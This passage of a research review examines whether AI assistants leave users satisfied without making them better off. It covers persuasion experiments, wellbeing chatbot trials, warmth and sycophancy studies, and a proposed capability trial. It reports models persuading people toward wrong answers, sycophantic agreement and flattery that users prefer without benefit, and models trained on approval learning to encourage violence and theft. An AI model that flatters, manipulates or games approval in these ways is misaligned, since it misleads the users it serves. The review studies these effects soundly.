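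Grok 4 persuaded least in the second experiment, even though, as Chen and colleagues note, it had roughly doubled an earlier OpenAI model's score on a hard test of expert knowledge. The instruction to argue with facts, which had worked well in the *Science* experiments, cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Evidently, giving more information doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They infer this mainly from earlier work in which older models only matched campaign advertisements. Their own experiments can't separate the effect of capability from that of post-training, because they didn't hold post-training fixed.

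*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven studies containing 12 comparisons between models and people, points to smaller differences. On average, models and people were almost equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations. The GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

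This is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter. Each family had only three to five results, and the interval for the difference between Claude 3 and GPT-4 ran from −0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations, so the difference could be sizeable. The newest model was Claude 3.7, and most of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for format and topic together, they did find differences between families, with GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4. But they estimated six numbers from 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. The later experiments are better evidence about current models, while the meta-analysis shows how much early results depended on the setup.

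### How long the effect lasts and what it costs

Much of the effect fades within months. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

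This supports using later judgments to measure real satisfaction, at least after a single conversation, because users give their ratings when the conversation's influence is strongest. But the bookkeeper may talk to her assistant every day, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

Paid participants also sat through long arguments that most people might avoid. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) suggest that people's reluctance to have demanding political discussions may be the most important limit on AI persuasion outside experiments. This reluctance is a serious obstacle for campaigns that want to reach voters with a chatbot, but it protects users of assistants less, because they start the conversations themselves and often want to talk about their own problems.

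The price of computing is a much smaller obstacle. Companies charge by the token, with a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it reads. Prices vary and change often, so the following estimate assumes $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. It also assumes 294-word replies, as in the experiments with experts, conversations of seven turns (the average, rounded up), and four tokens for every three words.

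- **Writing:** 7 replies × 392 tokens ≈ 2,740 tokens, which cost about 7 cents.
- **Reading:** At each turn the model rereads the conversation so far. With 500 tokens of instructions and user messages of about 10 words (13 tokens), this comes to 7 × 500 + 21 × 392 + 28 × 13 ≈ 12,100 tokens, which cost about 6 cents.

The numbers 21 and 28 are the total times the model reads earlier replies and user messages, respectively. The conversation costs about 13 cents, or just over a cent at a tenth of these prices. Hidden reasoning before each reply would add to this cost. Writing 12 candidates for every reply would raise it to nearly 90 cents, not including the cost of scoring them.

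The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes of attention. They paid canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. At the assumed prices, attention costs far more than generating the AI's words, and an assistant's users give their attention for free. An honest answer costs as much to generate as a misleading one of the same length, so cheap conversations make both persuasion and help widely available without favouring either.

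### When the persuaded person has something to lose

These experiments can't show whether people ended up better or worse off, because political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong. Two other experiments rewarded people for choosing correctly.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the persuader would argue for the right or wrong answer.

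In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, of the University of Bayreuth, had investors choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. If the index doesn't change, someone investing 100 units at a time gets back (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 from the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 from the second. Any change in the index multiplies both amounts equally, so the second fund always returns more. For someone investing 45 units at a time, the first always returns more. The fund that always returns less is called dominated, though the difference here is only 2% to 3%.

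| Task and adviser | Chose well without advice | Adviser argued for the better option | Adviser argued for the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% |
| Quiz, paid person | 70% | 78% | 62% |
| Funds, GPT-5 mini | 64% | 87% | 34% |
| Funds, paid person | 64% | 80% | 49% |

In both tasks, the AI helped more than people did when it argued for the better option and did more harm when it argued for the worse one. Whether such an adviser is worth having depends on how often it is right. On the quiz, good advice from Claude added 12.2 points and bad advice cost 15.1. If Claude argues for the right answer a share *s* of the time, the average benefit is

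12.2*s* − 15.1(1 − *s*)

which is positive only when *s* is above 55%. The threshold for the chatbot in the fund experiment is also 55%, from a gain of 23.6 points and a loss of 29.3. If Claude were right 90% of the time, it would add 9.5 points, compared with 6.2 for a human adviser who was right equally often. This assumes that people's trust does not change as they learn how reliable the adviser is. Persuasiveness is thus an advantage in an assistant that is usually right, and making a model more persuasive can improve users' decisions if its accuracy holds up.

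People could partly resist persuasion. Quiz takers followed Claude less as the quiz went on, though the decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Greubel and colleagues warned some investors that the chatbot came from a bank that might profit from their choice, but this made no detectable difference. Being good at the task didn't offer much protection either. Among investors who put larger sums into the fund, 88% chose well without advice, but only 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

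### From opinions to satisfaction

The fund experiment also measured reported satisfaction directly, by asking investors to rate the advice from 1 to 5 at the end. The average rating was 4.08 when the chatbot had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. Investors therefore rated the better advice higher, but only by a third of a point, while the share who chose well differed by 53 percentage points.

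Even that difference of a third of a point may not mean that misled investors noticed anything. About 66% of those who received bad advice followed it. They could have been as satisfied as the well-advised group, and the average for everyone who received bad advice would still be 3.75 if those who rejected it gave it about 3.1. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a bank could audit its chatbot when satisfaction is unusually low, but they add that measuring satisfaction can't replace comparing the products.

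When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed in the experiments with experts, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Whether participants thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

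These ratings bear on whether the result about post-training carries over from persuasion to satisfaction. The reward model in the *Science* experiments predicted changes of opinion, whereas a company's reward model predicts approval. Training on approval would have a similar effect only if people approve of the same features that persuade them, and these ratings suggest that they partly do. The company's other training signals would also have to be too weak to correct the resulting errors. Fact-checking might correct errors about the world, but it can't establish whether the bookkeeper will be happier in another job.

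Persuasive skill could also matter less for an assistant trained on approval than it did in these experiments. The models in the experiments had to argue for an assigned position, often against what the person believed, whereas the assistant can choose its position and simply agree with the bookkeeper. Persuasive skill would matter more when her own experience contradicts the assistant, for instance if she returned six months later to say that the new job was no better and the assistant convinced her that the move had been a success.

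People may be harder to persuade about their own lives than about public policy, because they know their own lives better. Knowing more about an issue gave people only slight protection in the experiments with experts, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But that result may not apply to job satisfaction, because people experience their jobs every day.

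None of the persuasion experiments described here measured changes in life satisfaction. They changed political opinions, quiz answers, choices of fund and donations of up to £1. The British trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing, but its assistant did not try to persuade people that their lives were going well. A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that works on a problem with them or to one that tries to convince them that things are already fine. It would record their life satisfaction that day and months later, along with other measures such as their income or a friend's assessment. Repeating the test with models of several sizes and identical post-training would show whether greater capability raises same-day satisfaction faster than it improves the other measures.

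## Trials that compare users' ratings with their wellbeing

Longer trials come closer to measuring real satisfaction. Researchers randomly assign people to an assistant or an alternative, then ask about their wellbeing days or weeks later. Most of these trials also record people's ratings of the assistant, so we can check whether ratings and wellbeing are correlated.

### Advice that people followed without lasting benefit

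The largest trial described here is the British one by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. About eight in nine then discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while the rest talked with it about a hobby. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, work and social life before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score, on which one point is roughly a standard deviation.

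Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem fared 0.09 points worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points, which could easily be chance, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. The 95% interval for the follow-up difference was −0.07 to 0.04, so the advice is very unlikely to have had an average benefit of even 0.05 points over a chat about hobbies. Since everyone talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

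The advice still influenced what people did. About 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of those who had received advice about a hobby. The share stayed above 60% when the advice involved large or hard-to-reverse steps.

The trial shows that the advice influenced participants without lasting benefit, but not that they were satisfied. Participants rated the advice straight after the conversation on points such as how concrete, safe and valuable it was. Luettgau and colleagues used those ratings to predict who would follow the advice, and only the intention to follow it and how surprising it was clearly helped predict this. They compared the groups' ratings only at the follow-up, when they asked whether the advice people had followed had made them feel better. People who had discussed a problem gave answers no more favourable than people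 who had discussed a hobby.

People felt better immediately after the hobby chat than after the other conversation, but neither group was better off weeks later. A developer who compared the two conversations by how people felt at the end would have chosen the hobby chat. An assistant trained on that measure might learn to steer users away from their problems.

Personalization helped slightly. When GPT-4o had access to people's demographic details and questionnaire answers, 78% of them followed its advice, compared with 74% when it didn't, and their wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. But personalized advice still did no better than the chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think personalization more likely offset a small harm from dwelling on a problem than made people happier.

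Participants who followed advice about a problem improved by 0.11 points more than those who didn't, but the corresponding difference among people who had talked about hobbies was 0.17 points. The first difference therefore doesn't show that the advice worked. People who follow advice of any kind may be more motivated to change, or may say they feel better because they think researchers hope to hear it. A company that looked only at its own users could easily misread data like these as evidence that its advice helped.

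Flattery may also make advice more influential. GPT-4o graded the transcripts, and in an exploratory analysis people more often followed advice from conversations it scored higher for flattery. Its overall sycophancy scores were not clearly related to whether people followed the advice. The researchers did not vary flattery, so the link may have another explanation. People who want validation may both prompt more flattery and follow advice more readily.

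The trial is a limited guide to ordinary use because it tested one conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a separate model blocked replies that it classified as harmful. Without that filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The average did not seem to mask harm to individuals, since roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group showed a marked worsening in symptoms of depression or anxiety.

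### Trials in which users improved

Two chatbots designed to improve wellbeing did better, at least compared with no chatbot. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot they had built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 254 adults who had been through a breakup. About half had one session of around 20 minutes, while the others only answered surveys in the same app. The chatbot asks what happened, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helps the user question it. Because language models tend to agree with users, each turn uses two calls to Claude, one to write the reply and one to check whether the conversation has really challenged the belief.

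After a week, scores on a breakup distress scale that runs from 16 to 64 had fallen by 9.2 points among chatbot users and 3.7 points among control participants, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations (*d* = 0.70). If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen chatbot user would improve more than a randomly chosen control participant about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. After about a month, the effect size was 0.26, which corresponds to 57%.

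On the day, chatbot users were also more willing to recommend the app (7.9 against 5.8 out of 10, *d* = 0.92) and rated it higher for empathy and trust. An assistant that challenges people can therefore be both popular and useful, although some users found its directness uncomfortable. We can't tell from these group averages whether the people who liked the chatbot most also recovered most.

In standard deviations, one possible common scale, ratings exceeded the benefit by 0.22 after a week (0.92 − 0.70) and by 0.66 after a month (0.92 − 0.26). The gap grew because the control group kept recovering; chatbot users' distress did not rebound. Even after five weeks, the control group's average distress was higher than the chatbot group's had been after one. Getting over a breakup a month sooner is a real benefit even if everyone eventually recovers, so the wider gap does not show that satisfaction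 with the chatbot was mostly unfounded. The ratings are also an imperfect measure, because control participants were rating an app that had only given them surveys.

The trial has other weaknesses. A third of participants did not complete the one-week survey. Only chatbot users saw a "breakup recovery score" in the app, which may have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues designed the chatbot they tested. They warn that small trials with an inactive control group tend to exaggerate effects, and they cite a much larger study of 12 brief digital treatments for depression. Nearly all of those treatments led to immediate improvement, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

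Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found smaller benefits from Flourish, an app that combines an AI chatbot with exercises such as keeping a journal or complimenting a friend. They gave the app to about half of 486 students at three American colleges for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. By the end, app users reported more positive emotions (*d* = 0.33) and did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. On some of these measures, the app users held steady while the waiting-list group declined. The groups did not differ detectably in negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

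Most of the positive results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, so some may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it. Researchers without these ties led recruitment and data collection.

The trial's best evidence on users' opinions comes from an open question about what using the app was like. Without being prompted to, 58% of participants described an improvement in their overall wellbeing. This percentage measures something different from the effect on positive emotions, where a randomly chosen app user would score higher than someone on the waiting list about 59% of the time. The 58% sounds more impressive, but a person can truthfully describe a small improvement. Students on the waiting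 list might also have described improvements if someone had asked them about their term.

### Ratings and outcomes for different versions of one assistant

Trials that compare using an assistant with not using one can't separate the effect of its design from the effects of users' getting attention and hoping to feel better. Three other studies compared versions of the same assistant, which makes it easier to see whether a feature people like also helps them.

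Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, ran a seven-week trial of a chatbot that comments on people's food diaries. One group received messages from fixed templates. A second group received versions of these messages reworded by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A third group received the reworded messages and counselling from a Llama model trained on expert-checked supportive replies. Before the trial, 20 other people compared some of the original and reworded messages. They preferred the reworded message about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time.

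The preferred wording did not lead to better diets. The researchers compared the three groups in pairs on calories and five nutrients, and only one of the 18 comparisons was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Mood didn't differ significantly either. The group with counselling used the chatbot on more days, but its chatbot also offered counselling every Friday.

The trial had only 81 participants, so it could have missed moderate benefits. It also couldn't compare ratings and outcomes directly, because the people who preferred the new wording were not the people trying to eat better. Over half of the users whose chatbot included a language model complained that it had trouble understanding them, compared with 32% of those whose chatbot used templates, even though the same software interpreted both groups' requests. Fluent replies may have led people to expect more.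 If so, better wording can make users more critical, which would make satisfaction without real benefit less likely.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), participants rated an AI exercise coach and tried to change their behaviour. The researchers, four of whom work at Sony, built three versions of the coach on GPT-4o. One avoided empathy, one responded as GPT-4o normally does, and one followed a scheme based on how health professionals respond to patients. Participants switched versions each week for six weeks.

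Participants rated the version without empathy slightly more useful than the most empathetic one (4.06 against 3.87 out of 5). Yet over an average week, their daily steps rose by 99 with the most empathetic version and fell by 96 with the one without empathy. At face value, these results mean that warmth helped people more than they realized, whereas the usual worry is that people overrate it.

But only 13 people provided usable data, and neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error on the changes in steps were more than 800 either way. A review that the researchers cite found that older exercise chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day, so this trial could have missed an effect that large. Participants' confidence and intention to follow the advice did rise significantly faster with the most empathetic version. Dropouts may also have distorted the ratings. Half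 of those who left early had last talked to the version without empathy, and if they left because they disliked it, the remaining ratings make it look better than it was.

Ratings can also rise when the assistant does not change. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model was given earlier conversations in one group and people's answers to a long survey in another, while in the third it started afresh each day. In all three groups, people rated the model as more useful and competent, and felt closer to it, as the days passed. Usefulness ratings rose by 0.14 points a session, or just over half a point from the first day to the last, and personalization made no clear difference to the trend.

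Ratings may have risen because people learned to ask better questions and so got more help from the model. They may also have risen without any extra help, because people grew fond of the model or used to its style. The study can't separate these explanations, because it did not compare the groups' wellbeing and had no group without AI. It found that, by the end of the week, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Most had become less comfortable asking people, which could eventually make poor advice harder to notice.

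### What the comparison groups can show

| Trial | Length | Comparison group | What users reported | What changed in their lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice from GPT-4o | 20 minutes, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Chat with GPT-4o about hobbies | Advice helped no more than in the hobby group | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
| Breakup chatbot | About 20 minutes, follow-ups after a week and a month | Surveys only | More willing to recommend it (*d* = 0.92) | Less distress (*d* = 0.70, then 0.26) |
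| Flourish app | 6 weeks | Waiting list | 58% described better overall wellbeing | More positive emotions (*d* = 0.33), no change in depression, anxiety or stress |
| Nutrition chatbot | 7 weeks | Version with fixed templates | Outside raters preferred the new wording 65% of the time | No consistent change in diet or mood |
| Exercise coach | 6 weeks | Same people using other versions | Less empathy seemed slightly more useful (not significant) | Steps rose slightly more with empathy (not significant) |
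| Personalized relationship advice | 5 days | Same model without personalization | Usefulness and closeness rose in every group | Wellbeing not compared |

The trials that showed clear benefits compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while GPT-4o's advice showed no lasting benefit compared with another conversation. This difference in controls may matter more than the difference between the assistants. The breakup chatbot's benefit might have been much smaller if it had been compared with 20 minutes of pleasant conversation, and GPT-4o's advice might have looked helpful next to a waiting list. These results therefore don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer model, gives people more real help than GPT-4o did.

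None of these trials shows as clear a gap between ratings and wellbeing as we would expect if assistants left users satisfied but no better off. When researchers measured both in the same people, the two mostly agreed in direction or the differences were too uncertain to interpret. The nutrition trial is the best example of a preference without a benefit, but it relied on outside raters.

A clear gap for one assistant also would not show that the gap widens as assistants become more persuasive. Users might rate an assistant 8 out of 10 even though a good trial found that it had done nothing for them. If they had given a 9 to an earlier, less persuasive assistant that was equally unhelpful, the gap would have shrunk.

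The nutrition trial comes closest to varying capability, because it compares templates with a language model. But the model mainly reworded messages, so the trial tested a change in style more than in capability. The other trials either used the same model for everyone who had a chatbot or did not set out to vary the model's capability.

### A trial that would vary capability

A better trial would recruit people who face a decision like the bookkeeper's and give them an assistant for six months, since the effects of a single conversation fade. It would need seven groups:

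- Three groups would use a small, a medium and a large model from one family, all trained in the same way to earn users' ratings on the day.
- Three would use the same models, trained instead to satisfy experienced advisers who read the whole conversation.
- One would have no assistant and would rely on whatever help people normally find.

Comparing models of different sizes within the groups trained on users' ratings would show whether the gap between ratings and wellbeing widens with capability. If it widened in those groups but not in the groups trained on advisers' judgments, the training signal would be partly responsible. Three sizes are better than two because a new ability to persuade might appear only above a certain size. Including a group without an assistant would show whether any of the models improved people's wellbeing.

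Users would rate each important piece of advice on the day, then rate the same advice six months later, knowing how things had turned out. Using the same question and scale both times avoids having to convert ratings into wellbeing. If *R* is the average rating on the day and *L* the average later rating, capability widens the gap when

(*R* − *L*) for the large model > (*R* − *L*) for the small model

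For example, suppose the small model scores 7.0 on the day and 6.0 later, while the large one scores 8.5 and 6.8. The large model gives better advice by either measure, but the gap between its two scores is 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the small model. A trial that recorded only ratings on the day, or only later outcomes, would show the improvement but not the wider gap.

Using an assistant for six months could also influence the later ratings, so the researchers would need to check them against other measures. These could include wellbeing questionnaires that users complete away from the assistant, employment and income records, and a friend's assessment. If users of the large model praised its advice six months later but did no better than others on any of these measures, its influence on their judgment might have lasted.

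Such a trial would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations in wellbeing between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

15.7(1 − *r*²) / *d*²

people, where *r* is the correlation between their wellbeing at the start and at the end. Luettgau and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.89 over two to three weeks, but people's lives change more in six months. With *r* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.1, each group needs about 800 people, or 5,600 in all. If a third dropped out, as in the breakup trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,400. Testing whether the effect of size differs between the two kinds of training would take roughly twice as many. The political persuasion experiments in *Science* had almost 77,000 participants, though for minutes instead of months.

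Researchers have already run longitudinal trials that vary how sycophantic or relationship-seeking an assistant is, so much of the method exists, but the ethical problem is harder. When Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users' approval alone, the models learned to encourage violence and theft, and no responsible team would give real people such a model without safeguards. A filter like the one in the British trial would block the most dangerous replies, but it would also remove some of the behaviour being studied. The result would then apply to assistants with similar filters and could understate the gap that approval training produces without them.

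## Trials that test whether users notice over time

Trials that vary how warm or flattering an assistant is can help test the main counterargument, that users eventually notice when they are being flattered. A user rates a conversation before she has seen the results of its advice, but over months she sees how things turn out. If an assistant tells the bookkeeper that all her plans are sound, some will soon fail, including some that her friends had warned her about. She can then notice that the assistant praises whatever she proposes, even if she doesn't catch each instance of flattery. Since it praises good and bad plans equally often, its praise is no evidence that a plan is good. In the cost model, the detection rate δ would rise with experience. More persuasive wording wouldn't help the assistant for long, because she would learn to discount its praise.

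If this is right, a flattering assistant's ratings should fall over the weeks relative to a plainer one's, and people should lose interest in using it.

### Warmth that lost some of its appeal

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied its warmth with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The coldest of the five versions (−1 on the researchers' scale) was formal and avoided any hint of a relationship. The warmest (+1) joked, talked about feelings and experiences of its own, and expressed interest in getting closer. At 0 the model behaved as usual. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version,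 and to either personal topics or policy debates.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Except for health, the differences are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Steady |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
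| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Compared at the end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | Compared at the end |

The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank by 62%, as the counterargument predicts, but more than half of the change came from people growing to like the cold models more. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session, while ratings of the warm ones fell by only 0.17, or about 3 points over the month. This looks more like novelty wearing off than like people discovering that they had been fooled. Still, developers who compared only first conversations would have overstated warmth's lasting advantage by about 7 points.

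The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that users can judge well. People never rated the warm models as more helpful, and the health questionnaires showed no benefit from warmth. A company that asked users how helpful the assistant was, instead of how engaging it was, would have seen no reason to make it warmer. However, users made the same judgment in the first week as in the last, so they didn't learn it from experience.

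Participants' desire to keep using the assistant did not track how much they liked it. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less, and estimate that warmth added one such person for every 23 people exposed to it. Sadness is only a rough sign of dependence. At the end, 44% of participants took extra time to say goodbye to the model, but on average the warm versions did not clearly increase that share. Participants had also signed up for daily conversations, so the trial can't show whether people who had lost interest would have stopped using an ordinary product.

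Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of around +0.5, and the warmest version scored lower. Users' dislike of too much warmth therefore limits how warm training on their ratings would make an assistant. But that limit is close to the level at which people become most attached, so it protects them only from the most extreme version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023, though not necessarily because they were more capable.

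The choice of topic produced a similar split between what people said and what they did. Those who discussed personal matters rated the conversations as less and less helpful. This matched their emotional health, which was slightly worse at the end of the month than that of people who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Yet even though they noticed that the assistant was less helpful, they came to rely on it more, for example by acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. They scored higher than the policy group on this measure, and the gap grew from 7.2 points to 10.1.

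### Agreement that kept its appeal

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied whether the AI agreed with users but kept the instructions about tone the same, to separate agreement from friendliness. In their longest study, 1,364 US adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three versions of GPT-4o or had none. The first version supported the user's views, the second offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the third challenged the user. The suggested topics involved possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

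Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the other two. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. Over the three weeks, users of both the sycophantic and the neutral version came to feel more understood, but this happened faster with the sycophantic one. Other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

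The sycophantic version's higher ratings did not correspond to any measured benefit. Its users did not feel more understood by others or more aware that they might be wrong than users of the neutral version, and emotional wellbeing did not differ between the versions. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. This comes closer to showing a gap between reported and real satisfaction than the trials of wellbeing chatbots do, because the versions differed only in how they responded to people's views.

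The lower social satisfaction is harder to interpret. It was an exploratory measure, and the difference is small. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People normally feel better understood by other people than by an AI, but this difference was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic version, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. The narrowing statistically accounts for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. If they are right, people judged their friendships more harshly even though the friendships had not become worse. A wellbeing scale that includes questions about friends would then record a change in standards as a loss of wellbeing.

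In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say their chosen version gave the most useful advice.

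This is a problem for the counterargument, which assumes that people will reject flattery once they recognize it. Some of these participants may have had a fair idea that they were choosing flattery and wanted it anyway. But each conversation lasted only three turns, and nobody had yet acted on the advice.

#### Why the two trials differ

The two trials conflict most directly on feeling understood, which fell in the British trial and rose in the American one. This may be partly because the trials measured it differently. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the model. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every conversation, when the effect of the last reply was fresh. The trials also used different models, and half of the British participants discussed policy. The topic does not explain the British decline, however, because it occurred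 in every group.

A more interesting explanation is that researchers varied warmth in one trial and agreement in the other. A warm model's jokes and stories are about the model, and they may become repetitive after 20 conversations. Agreement is about the user's latest problem, so it is new each time. A model that behaves like a friend may also lead people to expect a growing closeness that never comes, while one that agrees with them doesn't create that expectation. Neither trial tests this explanation, but a trial that varied warmth and agreement independently, with the same model and questions, could.

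If the explanation is right, time protects users from an assistant's charm, which wears off, but not from its agreement with them. Charm alone would not have led the bookkeeper to resign, but agreement might have, and its appeal lasted over three weeks.

### How agreement passes for good judgment

Users can discount agreement only if they recognize it as agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 2,405 people to rate answers about personal conflicts. In two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

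People rated the sycophantic answers as 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that varied only the AI's answers, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". In a preprint of the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the model was sycophantic, so the word seems to reflect what people expect of a computer more than what they observed. Sycophantic answers had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective.

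Suspicion of AI did not reduce its influence either. In one experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it shifted their judgment just as much. Distrusting AI in general is evidently different from recognizing that a particular answer is one-sided.

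The live experiment makes people's judgment look worse than it is. Its comparison model gave disapproving responses whatever participants had done, and some participants had probably been in the right, so those participants had good reason to rate it lower. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because outsiders had already found the person at fault. All three experiments involved a single encounter, so they show how people see agreement before it has any consequences.

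#### True examples that mislead

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. They adapted a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule is that all three numbers are even.

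Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and 40% likely that any even numbers will do. An agreeable assistant shows her 8-10-12. That series is much more probable under the narrow rule, because the broad rule allows so many others. If it is ten times as probable, the odds in favour of the narrow rule rise from 1.5:1 to 15:1, a probability of 94%. A second series of this kind raises the odds to 150:1, a probability of more than 99%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the examples come at random from the true rule. The assistant chose them to fit her guess and would have shown her the same series whichever rule was true.

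Batista and Griffiths prove a general version. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability a user gives to hypothesis *h*, and suppose that she tells the assistant a hypothesis *h\** drawn from these probabilities. The assistant then picks an example *d* with probability *p*(*d*|*h\**). Averaged over the hypotheses that users might share and the examples they might see, the updated probability of *h* is

Σ_d [ *p*(*d*|*h*)*p*(*h*) / Σ_h′ *p*(*d*|*h′*)*p*(*h′*) ] × Σ_h\* *p*(*d*|*h\**)*p*(*h\**) = *p*(*h*)

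The denominator equals the sum on the right, so they cancel. Across many users, average belief in the true rule does not change, even as each user becomes more certain of the hypothesis she happened to share.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 showed 557 participants a series of numbers in three rounds, beginning with 2-4-6. In each round, they guessed the rule behind the numbers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

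| How the assistant chose the next series | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions, the model behaved much as it did when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Participants became more confident, but hardly any found the rule. Five times as many found it when they were given random series, and the others at least realized that they didn't know the rule.

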